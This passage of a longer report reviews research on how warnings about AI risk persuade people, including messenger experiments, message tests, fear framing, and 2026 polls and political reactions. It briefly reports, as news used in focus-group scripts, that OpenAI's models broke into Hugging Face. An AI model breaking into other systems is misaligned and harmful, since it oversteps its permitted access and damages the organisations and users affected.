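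Committing to reforms also helped a researcher and rejecting them hurt, but the extent of the reforms made no difference. This is good news for scientists who are nervous about admitting mistakes, but it should worry anyone who hopes that public opinion will hold AI companies to account, because it suggests that a company could get as much credit for promising a small change as a large one. The comparison is loose, since a psychologist who admits to sloppy methods isn't admitting to something that might kill his listeners. An AI researcher who says "we have no plan" may seem honest but still leave listeners wondering why he continues the work.

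### Tests with messages about AI

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested warnings about AI on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests.

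The script for the July round argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, which had come out in full between the rounds. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

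Engagious concludes that a real example made the difference. That is believable, but the tests are weak evidence for it. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no numbers for these. It also didn't randomly assign people to the scripts, so the July and August groups may have differed to begin with. They also met weeks apart, during a summer full of news about AI.

The script also changed in other ways. The August version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed people who were about to say so. Participants did bring up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The new script also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which was better received. Any of these changes might have made listeners more receptive to the rest.

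Even if the incident was responsible, the comparison is weak evidence about insiders in general. The three people Engagious removed all run companies that sell AI and are famous enough for participants to have opinions about them already. A conservative who dislikes Altman might still listen to an engineer he has never heard of. The July groups also supported the six safety policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so disbelieving the executives did not stop people from wanting regulation.

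A randomised experiment on a different AI risk found that the messenger hardly mattered. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short text about AI and energy, and the fifth read nothing. Two texts were positive and said that AI could cut the energy that buildings use. The other two were negative and said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. One text of each kind cited a scientist or scientific study, and the other cited a news article.

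Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. The table shows how far each text moved the average rating, compared with the group that read nothing.

| Text | Citing a scientist or study | Citing a news article |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the content moved opinion by about 50 points, while changing the source moved it by two at most. The source made a statistically significant difference to only one of the outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. With so many outcomes, one such result could easily be chance. They also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, which found that the framing of a message mattered and the messenger didn't.

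Insiders may still have an advantage despite this result. The two versions differed by only a few words, which many participants may not have noticed. A news article about energy use normally reports what scientists have found, so both versions implied scientific backing. Neither source had anything to lose, and Eagly, Wood and Chaiken would not have predicted much difference between two speakers whom nobody suspects of bias. The result is better evidence against the simpler idea that putting the word "scientist" on a warning makes people believe it.

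### What a direct test would look like

Neither Engagious nor Brodeur and colleagues compared the speakers who matter most for AI warnings: employees who resign, executives who stay and academics with no stake in a company. An experiment could do this cheaply. All participants would read the same warning, randomly attributed to an employee who had resigned and given up his shares, an employee who had stayed, a chief executive, a university professor or no one. The speakers should be fictional, so that participants' opinions of Musk don't affect the results.

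The researchers would also need to measure what people expect each speaker to say. Wood did this with a separate group of 79 students, who estimated how likely Jim was to take each position before reading his argument. For AI, this would show whether a warning from a chief executive surprises the public, and the dispute about sales pitches depends on that. After the warning, participants should say separately whether the speaker means it, whether he knows what he is talking about, whether the claim is true and whether they support a particular law. If a resignation works as the 1978 experiment implies, it should raise ratings of the speaker's sincerity more than ratings of his knowledge.

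Some participants should read a reassurance from the same speakers instead of the warning. Walster's team had to have the criminal argue both sides to tell that the position he argued made him persuasive. If a former employee is equally convincing when he says that AI is safe, people are responding to his knowledge of the industry, and his sacrifice adds little.

Such a study would need about 400 people in each group, or 2,000 for the five, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting what psychologists usually call a small effect, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two speakers. Brodeur and colleagues had roughly that many. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many people. Testing whether the gap between two speakers changes when they reassure instead of warn takes about twice as many people in each group as the basic comparison.

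Half the participants should also read a hostile reply, such as a claim that the speaker wants attention or is helping to sell AI, because a prominent warning usually draws a response soon. A speaker who has given up shares or a job might be only slightly more persuasive at first but much more persuasive after an attack. That could be the main benefit of the sacrifice, and an experiment that showed people only the warning would miss it.

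## Which messages about AI risk persuade, and which put people off?

A warning about AI can change what people believe about the danger, how much they worry about it, which policies they support, or what they do. Someone may believe that AI could end humanity and still worry more about paying rent, and a voter who wants strict laws may never tell a politician that they do. Campaigners mostly want support and action, but most experiments on AI warnings measure belief because it is easier. Changes in belief don't reliably show whether the rest have changed. When researchers had chatbots try to persuade almost 15,000 people on various subjects, the chatbots got many more of them to sign real petitions, but larger effects on attitudes did not go with larger effects on behaviour.

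### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics of the extinction frame fear that it draws attention away from discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British.

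Participants saw five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years, and how significant it would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

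| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat readier to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. If they had distracted people from AI's present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. It fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce the drop. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points, which would be small even if it were real.

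Hoes and Gilardi describe these results as evidence about concern, but the ratings in the table measure beliefs about how likely and how serious each harm is. Participants in every group thought existential harm was less likely than present harm, and about equally serious if it happened. People can worry about a disaster they think is unlikely, so the ratings do not show which danger worried participants more.

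The experiments also tested only one form of distraction, measuring what individuals thought just after reading headlines. Critics such as Kayser-Bril are worried about how legislators spend their time. A parliament has limited hours, so a committee could neglect present harms even if every voter still cared about them. Hoes is suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

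### How arguments change people's estimates

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an attempt to find out which reasons convince people that AI is dangerous. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

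In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same, although many of those who lowered theirs said they had found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts dropped the counterarguments from the main round of 500 people. In that round, 20 per cent raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent kept them the same, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points.

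AI Impacts describes these polls as casual, and the first round was tiny. The main round included a dummy argument, only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. People evidently give polite or careless answers to such questions, so a shift of one or two points could easily be noise.

The reversal is still plausible because it fits older research. In a 1999 review of experiments on two-sided messages, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe found that mentioning objections and refuting them persuades people more than ignoring them, while mentioning them without refuting them persuades people less. Newspapers often quote a sceptic near the end of a story about a warning, with no reply. Experiments in which participants read only the warning, including Hoes and Gilardi's, probably overstate how effective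 warnings are.

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then spent about 35 minutes answering questions and objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values. Soares and Kestin report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

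| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' estimates shifted most, and a lower starting point doesn't explain this because all the groups began with similar estimates. People who already know the arguments presumably learn less from another hour of them. The fall among experts amounts to two people out of ten, which is too few to show that expertise leads to scepticism. Attendees also rated their familiarity only after the talk, so those who had just changed their minds might have felt that they had known very little before.

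The study had no comparison group, and the speaker helped write the study of his own talk. About half of the 180 people in the room are missing from the matched results. Those who stayed for a second survey may have liked the talk more, and some may have felt obliged to report a higher number. The results are fair evidence that a long, two-sided discussion can change the views of interested newcomers, but little evidence of how a post on X would affect people.

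In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a long "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is closer to the subject of extinction warnings, did not clearly change.

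The first result is the most reliable, because participants answered the same question about society before and after reading. The questions about safety testing differed between the two surveys and always came in the same order, so the later ones may simply have led to gloomier answers. Hou and colleagues also compared the 97 readers' answers only with their earlier ones, not with those of a group that had read something neutral.

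Another 718 people in the same study read neutral articles that either described AI in human terms, with phrases about how models "think", or avoided such terms. The wording had little or no effect on nearly every opinion the team measured. Ball's complaint that phrases such as "gone rogue" make AI sound powerful may be right as a criticism of the writing. But reading such language once does not seem to change many minds, though years of exposure might.

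Researchers find much larger effects when they ask people whether a message changed their views. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot in which participants spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. In the AI Impacts poll, which compared estimates before and after, 65 per cent gave the same answer both times. People who are asked directly can easily say what they think the questioner wants to hear, so the pilot's figures are poor evidence of how many changed their views.

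### Jobs and children against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random. Participants picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

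Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk had the lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. The messages about children scored the most consistently. One unpopular line about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health, since each theme's score came from only three sentences.

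This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages that they might all rate as "important" if asked about each alone. But it only ranks the messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people, and the highest-ranked might persuade few. The result therefore does not contradict Hoes and Gilardi, who found that extinction headlines raised belief compared with no headlines, because a message can have that effect and still rank below others.

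The test also didn't require anyone to act. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed a problem with their winning message in focus groups. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

They offer three psychological reasons for the weakness of extinction messages:

- *Avoiding thoughts of death.* According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding on to what they already believe.
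- *Misjudging exponential growth.* People underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it keeps doubling, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic.
- *Lack of personal reference.* People engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The test did not examine any of these reasons, and Trippenbach and colleagues say they inferred them from research on other subjects. The first is hard to reconcile with their own results. Messages about children did very well, and participants in the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. People were evidently willing to think about death when they could picture the victims. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also counts against the first reason, because it was influential even though it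 reminded viewers of death for two hours. Trippenbach and colleagues explain its influence by saying that viewers had memories or pictures of bombed cities to relate it to, which supports the third reason.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to engage the public in AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The researchers take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish for the message about it to come last. But Seismic had already published a survey suggesting that jobs and relationships were the best subjects for campaigns, and the test supported that strategy.

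Extinction also came last in a British trial in March 2026. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with other harms, environmental damage scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The post doesn't explain how the lab calculated the index, so extinction's score of 14 can't be read as 14 per cent of the effect of environmental damage.

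Jobs may have come first in the American test because environmental damage was not among its themes. It matters more that two teams using different methods in different countries both found that extinction came last.

The British trial also measured action, as the lab had promised in its funding proposal, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That share is impressive, but the post doesn't break it down by which harm participants read about. The post also compares the roughly 300 people at PauseAI's largest protest with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania. Signing a petition is far easier than marching through London, so we can learn very little about the two causes from the comparison.

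In a 2023 survey, 342 Americans who disagreed with that year's extinction statement gave reasons that partly fit these rankings. Thirty-six per cent said that other problems mattered more, 23 per cent that AI would not cause extinction, and 22 per cent that it was not a threat yet; some gave more than one reason. Only 3 per cent dismissed the idea as science fiction, which is surprising given how often critics and focus groups bring up films. The statement may have provoked the most common objection by ranking AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people who rejected that comparison might have agreed to a statement without it. The survey recorded only the reasons people gave, though, and people are not always good judges of why they believe something.

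A campaign that leads with jobs or children may also win laws that do little to reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over chatbots and suicide will produce safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, measures that could later help against larger dangers. They admit it might produce only age limits. A ban on companion chatbots for children could be a good law, but it wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model.

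### Making a distant danger feel close

If extinction messages fail because people cannot relate them to their own lives, making the danger personal should help. Experiments on other subjects suggest that this works for some outcomes but not others. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about how a policy failure would affect them. One experiment, with 1,007 people, concerned cuts to American science funding, and participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The other, with 894 people, concerned a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated.

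The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary.

| Compared with reading the expert's story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Support for policy | +0.16 | +0.54 |

Writing the story made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it increased policy support much more for satellites. It didn't significantly change support for science funding compared with writing about something unrelated. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides Americans less. They also measured policy support in more detail in the satellite experiment, which may explain some of the difference. As at Harvard, people who knew little about the subject tended to be affected more.

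*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested climate messages on 1,654 people. Some read a letter from an imaginary person or child living in the future, and others read a factual report. The letters did not significantly increase support for climate policy or donations to a reforestation charity, and personalised letters did no better than the other letters. Reading someone else's letter may have less effect than writing about one's own life for several minutes, and most people have also already made up their minds about climate change.

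A real event can make a danger concrete without a personalised story. Engagious found that people took catastrophe more seriously once a script described the attack on Hugging Face. That attack happened in July 2026, after both the American message test and the British trial. Extinction messages might rank higher if someone repeated those tests now, because campaigners can point to something that AI models have done. But listeners could accept that AI models broke into a technology company without believing that AI could kill everyone.

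### Fear

Psychologists have tested frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect, and the team found no circumstances in which they backfired. The messages worked better when they included advice on what to do about the danger.

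Research on climate change is less encouraging. In an experiment published in 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave students articles on global warming that began the same way but ended with either devastation or possible solutions. The dire ending made students more sceptical of global warming if they strongly believed that the world is just. Feinberg and Willer reasoned that a catastrophe that kills innocent people contradicts this belief, so some readers doubt the catastrophe to protect the belief. The main experiment had fewer than 100 students, so it suggests that some listeners may react this way, but not that everybody will.

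A much larger study in 2024 tested 11 kinds of climate message on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The gloomy message increased the proportion of people willing to share climate information on social media by about 12 percentage points, more than any other message. But people who read it did less of a tedious task that would have funded tree planting.

People frightened about their health can do more about it than people frightened about the climate. A smoker can quit and get most of the benefit herself, whereas one person's tree makes no noticeable difference to the climate. Extinction from AI is closer to the climate case, and perhaps even harder for one person to act on, since a reader frightened by Coxon has no way to make a model safer. The atomic scientists had the same difficulty in 1946, when they scared people about a danger that only governments could reduce.

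Only one experiment has directly compared fearful and hopeful messages about AI. Among its 1,200 American participants, a fearful message about catastrophic risk raised the sense of danger most, but a hopeful one produced the most support for regulation, partly because it convinced people that regulation could work. Both kinds of message did better than no message. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, so the best tone may depend on the policy. People may need to feel alarmed to support a pause and to believe that regulators can succeed to support a regulator.

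All of these effects are probably small. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, 2026) tested the ten best-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points. Those strategies had years of research behind them, so a new slogan about AI is unlikely to do much better after one reading.

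### Giving a probability or a date

Coxon gave a date and Hubinger gave a probability. Either can make a warning sound more exact, but the AI Impacts poll suggests that a probability can also reassure people. Of the poll's eleven arguments, the one that did worst at raising participants' estimates of the risk was that experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. A reader of the results pointed out that participants' median estimate was already 11 per cent before they read anything, so the 5 per cent figure may have led many to lower theirs. The ranking is uncertain because only about 45 people would have read each argument. But if the explanation is right, about half the public would find Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent", which horrified many people in the field, no worse than they had assumed.

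In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how admitting uncertainty about facts, such as an unemployment figure, affects trust. Adding a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. An AI researcher who has a range in mind should therefore probably state it. The parallel isn't exact, because statisticians calculate the range around an unemployment figure from data, whereas a range for the probability of human extinction is as much a personal judgement as the estimate itself.

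A warning that gives a date can lose credibility if the date passes and the predicted event hasn't happened. A 2009 study of American tornado warnings by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms, apparently because residents had learned to ignore them. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people deciding whether to treat roads before a possible frost also trusted forecasts less after many false alarms. They made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of frost, which suggests that stating a probability can protect a forecaster's credibility when the event does not happen.

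If this decade ends safely, critics will call Coxon's warning a failed prediction, even though his "could" allowed for that outcome. Hubinger's estimate would hold up much better, since he implied that the odds were probably in humanity's favour. But listeners may reasonably give less credit to a forecaster who takes so little risk of being proved wrong.

People who warn of extinction can't recover from a false alarm by being right the next time, as tornado forecasters can, because nobody would be left to give them credit. Every extinction warning that the public can look back on will therefore seem to have been false. Their best remedy is to forecast smaller events that should happen first if they are right. Coxon's claim that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" is a forecast of this kind, but nobody can check it until he says what he means by "soon" and "anything".

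## What did the warnings of September 2026 do to opinion and politics?

Experiments on warnings usually show people one message for a few minutes, but in September 2026 Americans heard warnings about the dangers of AI, and replies to them, for weeks. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of adults had kept up with reports that big AI developers wanted to slow down (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

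It is tempting to treat the month as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside researchers' control that reaches some people and misses others, so that researchers can compare the two groups. September was a weak one. The news reached most people, and those it missed were probably less interested in AI to begin with. That leaves comparisons over time, which can't separate the effect of Coxon's thread from the effects of everything else that happened that month. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, gives most of these dates:

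- *3 September.* Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI.
- *8 and 9 September.* Coxon resigns, and Hubinger publicly agrees with him.
- *11 September.* A reporter asks President Trump whether he has concerns about extinction. He says he has none, and that he worries about losing the AI race.
- *12 September.* Dario Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower gains in capability. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorse it. That weekend Coxon tells the BBC that people building AI are "genuinely frightened" and that the worst case could be two years away or less.
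- *14 September.* Trump calls the risk a hoax.
- *23 September.* Sanders and Casar formally unveil their bill.

The first large poll began on 13 September, after people had heard from Coxon, his colleagues, four famous executives and the president. Many also knew about the attack on Hugging Face, and the poll answers reflect all of this.

### High numbers, before and after

Public First, a London firm, ran that poll for Politico and questioned 2,064 American adults online. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent said it was almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. Based on this 63 per cent total, Landymore (2026) headlined his report *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But Public First asked about risk, not fear, and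 "moderate" was the most common of the three answers.

Other pollsters also found high levels of concern. The table draws on Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report of an October Reuters/Ipsos poll.

| Pollster | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|
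| Public First, for Politico | 13–15 September | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 73% worry that AI companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% say AI is developing too fast |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 5 October | 62% of registered voters worry that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future |

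Americans were already worried about AI before September 2026. In a YouGov survey for Yahoo in October 2025, 53 per cent said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent that humans would lose control of it (Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*). SmarterArticles compares the 53 per cent with Politico's 63 per cent and concludes that September "did move the numbers". But the two polls asked different questions, and a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent could call it both unlikely and a moderate risk.

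Another poll shows how much such differences can matter. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). So two polls from before the warnings differ by 26 points on almost the same subject. Half the people who expected destruction are unlikely to have changed their minds in eight months, so most of the gap probably comes from the wording and the choice of people. The ten-point gap between the Yahoo and Politico polls could easily have the same cause.

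Two pollsters repeated a question they had asked before. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39 per cent of adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest figure since it began asking in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin on the difference is about 4 points, so the 3-point rise could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a figure it described as little changed since March.

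Neither question mentions extinction, so people could have become more afraid of it without changing their minds about what AI does to society now. The polls are also too small to detect the effects that experiments suggest, since even the best-known climate messages shifted attitudes by only 1 to 4 points. Reuters/Ipsos would have needed about 4,000 people in each poll for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 36 to 39 per cent, but it had 1,277 in September. The warnings clearly didn't transform Americans' general opinion of AI, but they may have worsened it slightly.

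Opinion of AI was also worsening before anyone resigned. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had become more negative after improving for two years, with the largest shift among young adults. In March, 57 per cent of registered voters told NBC News that AI's costs outweighed its benefits, according to The Washington Times (2026). A rise in negative opinion between spring and autumn might therefore have happened without Coxon. Opposition to the government using AI to choose military targets, for example, rose from 49 per cent in August 2025 to 57 per cent in October 2026, but many other events in those 14 months could have contributed.

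Questioning the same people before and after 8 September would have been a better test. A poll already under way that day would also have helped, because pollsters could have compared the people they reached just before the thread with those they reached just after. The Politico, AP-NORC and September Reuters/Ipsos polls all began later.

The polls are more useful for showing what people want done, although wording matters here too. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing for the sake of the benefits, 48 per cent chose to pause and 31 per cent to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow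 development but not stop it. Some of the people who chose Public First's pause would presumably have chosen a slowdown if offered one. Support for independent safety standards is much broader, with 86 per cent telling Quinnipiac that they would require companies to meet them even if this slowed development.

### Distrusting the speakers, believing the message

In Quinnipiac's poll, 24 per cent of respondents had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74 per cent had little or none, including 45 per cent who had none. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. If both polls describe the same public, at least about 24 per cent of Americans distrust the leaders but think their warnings are sincere.

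Those views are easy to reconcile. Trusting a company's leaders usually means expecting them to treat you well, but believing their warning only requires thinking they are telling the truth on that occasion. A customer who wouldn't trust a car dealer with her savings would still listen if he told her his cars had faulty brakes. Like the criminal who argued for stronger courts, he seems to have no selfish reason to say it. Distrust can even make the warning more alarming, since a dangerous technology is worse in the hands of people who might cut corners.

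Many people may also have believed the message without relying on the speakers, as the Yahoo survey suggests. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said people could relate to *The Terminator*, but his own main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks (Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)).

The public's fear also differs somewhat from Coxon's. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents harming it. The questions about trust and sincerity were about leaders of AI companies, so we can't tell from the answers whether people are more likely to believe an employee who resigns than a chief executive who stays.

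### Concern without priority

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think most important. The Argument's poll is the best evidence on it, because it asked the same voters about extinction and about their priorities. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but most of them, a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two issues. Only 6 per cent of voters put AI in their top two. About 2 per cent did so and also thought extinction likely, so most of the 6 per cent must have had other reasons.

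That poll came before the warnings, and repeating it would be a good way to find out whether they raised AI's priority. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll doesn't quite do this, because it asked about threats, and voters can consider something a threat but vote on another issue, such as food prices. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reported that 84 per cent of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said the same about foreign competition (74 per cent), large companies (73 per cent) or illegal immigration (60 per cent). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is himself worried about AI, said at the time that AI was not most Americans' main concern and should not be.

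SmarterArticles argues that the warnings did not change what people did, but some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. It points out that AI was not among the 16 national problems in a March 2026 Gallup survey, in which health care came first. But respondents could only answer from that fixed list, so the survey doesn't show how many would have chosen AI if it had been included. The post also relies on PauseAI's small London march, but the march was in February, so it can't show how people responded to a warning in September.

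There is less evidence about action after the warnings. The Associated Press photographed a small group with signs outside a hearing on AI safety at New York's City Council. Data centres, by contrast, became a prominent issue in several races before the midterm elections of 3 November. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56 per cent of voters wanted to limit their construction. Data centres raise electricity bills and annoy the neighbours, and local councils can refuse to allow them. Opposing one gives people something to do about AI, which Coxon's thread did not, although stopping one building would do little about the danger he described.

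### The political response

Sanders and Casar announced their bill five days before Coxon posted his thread, so the thread can't have prompted it. CNN's report on his resignation also described the bill as already on its way. The thread did give Sanders a warning from inside the industry to cite just before he unveiled the bill. SmarterArticles says the bill's penalties follow those for illegal work on nuclear weapons, so the comparison with the atomic bomb has moved from open letters into proposed law.

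Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, also wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, called for federal action as well. But the House of Representatives was in recess until November, and by early October Congress had not passed a law regulating AI.

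Trump went from denying concern to attacking the people who expressed it. On 13 September he blamed "very negative forces" for the alarm. Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that he posted repeatedly on Truth Social the next day and asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had recast the debate in "starkly personal terms". David Sacks, Trump's leading adviser on AI, told CBS News in an interview, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

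Around the start of October, Trump said several leading developers had agreed to follow voluntary safety principles, including independent audits. The agreements set no consequences for breaking them. He may have been responding to the warnings, to the companies' requests or to voters. In that week's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 per cent of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, said his administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough.

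Political scientists would expect Trump's dismissal to pull his supporters away from the warnings, because people often adopt the views of leaders they like. The polls show differences between the parties, but mostly as differences of degree:

| View | Democratic side | Republican side |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% |
| Pause development (Politico) | 58% | 44% |
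| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% |
| Want stricter regulation of AI (Reuters/Ipsos, October) | 80% | 61% |

Politico compared people who voted for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in 2024, while the other two pollsters compared supporters of the parties. The gap between the two sides is smallest on the question about extinction. Landymore reports that people who thought destruction almost certain were evenly divided between Harris and Trump voters. But interviews for that poll ended the day after Trump's posts, so his supporters had little time to react. The gap is wider in the later polls, but these asked about speed and regulation instead of extinction, so we can't conclude that the parties moved apart. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in the spring that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all thought the government had done too little to regulate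 AI, so the warnings did not create the agreement across parties.

Neither party has gained much from the issue so far. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Only 31 per cent approved of how Trump was handling AI.

### The attacks on Coxon

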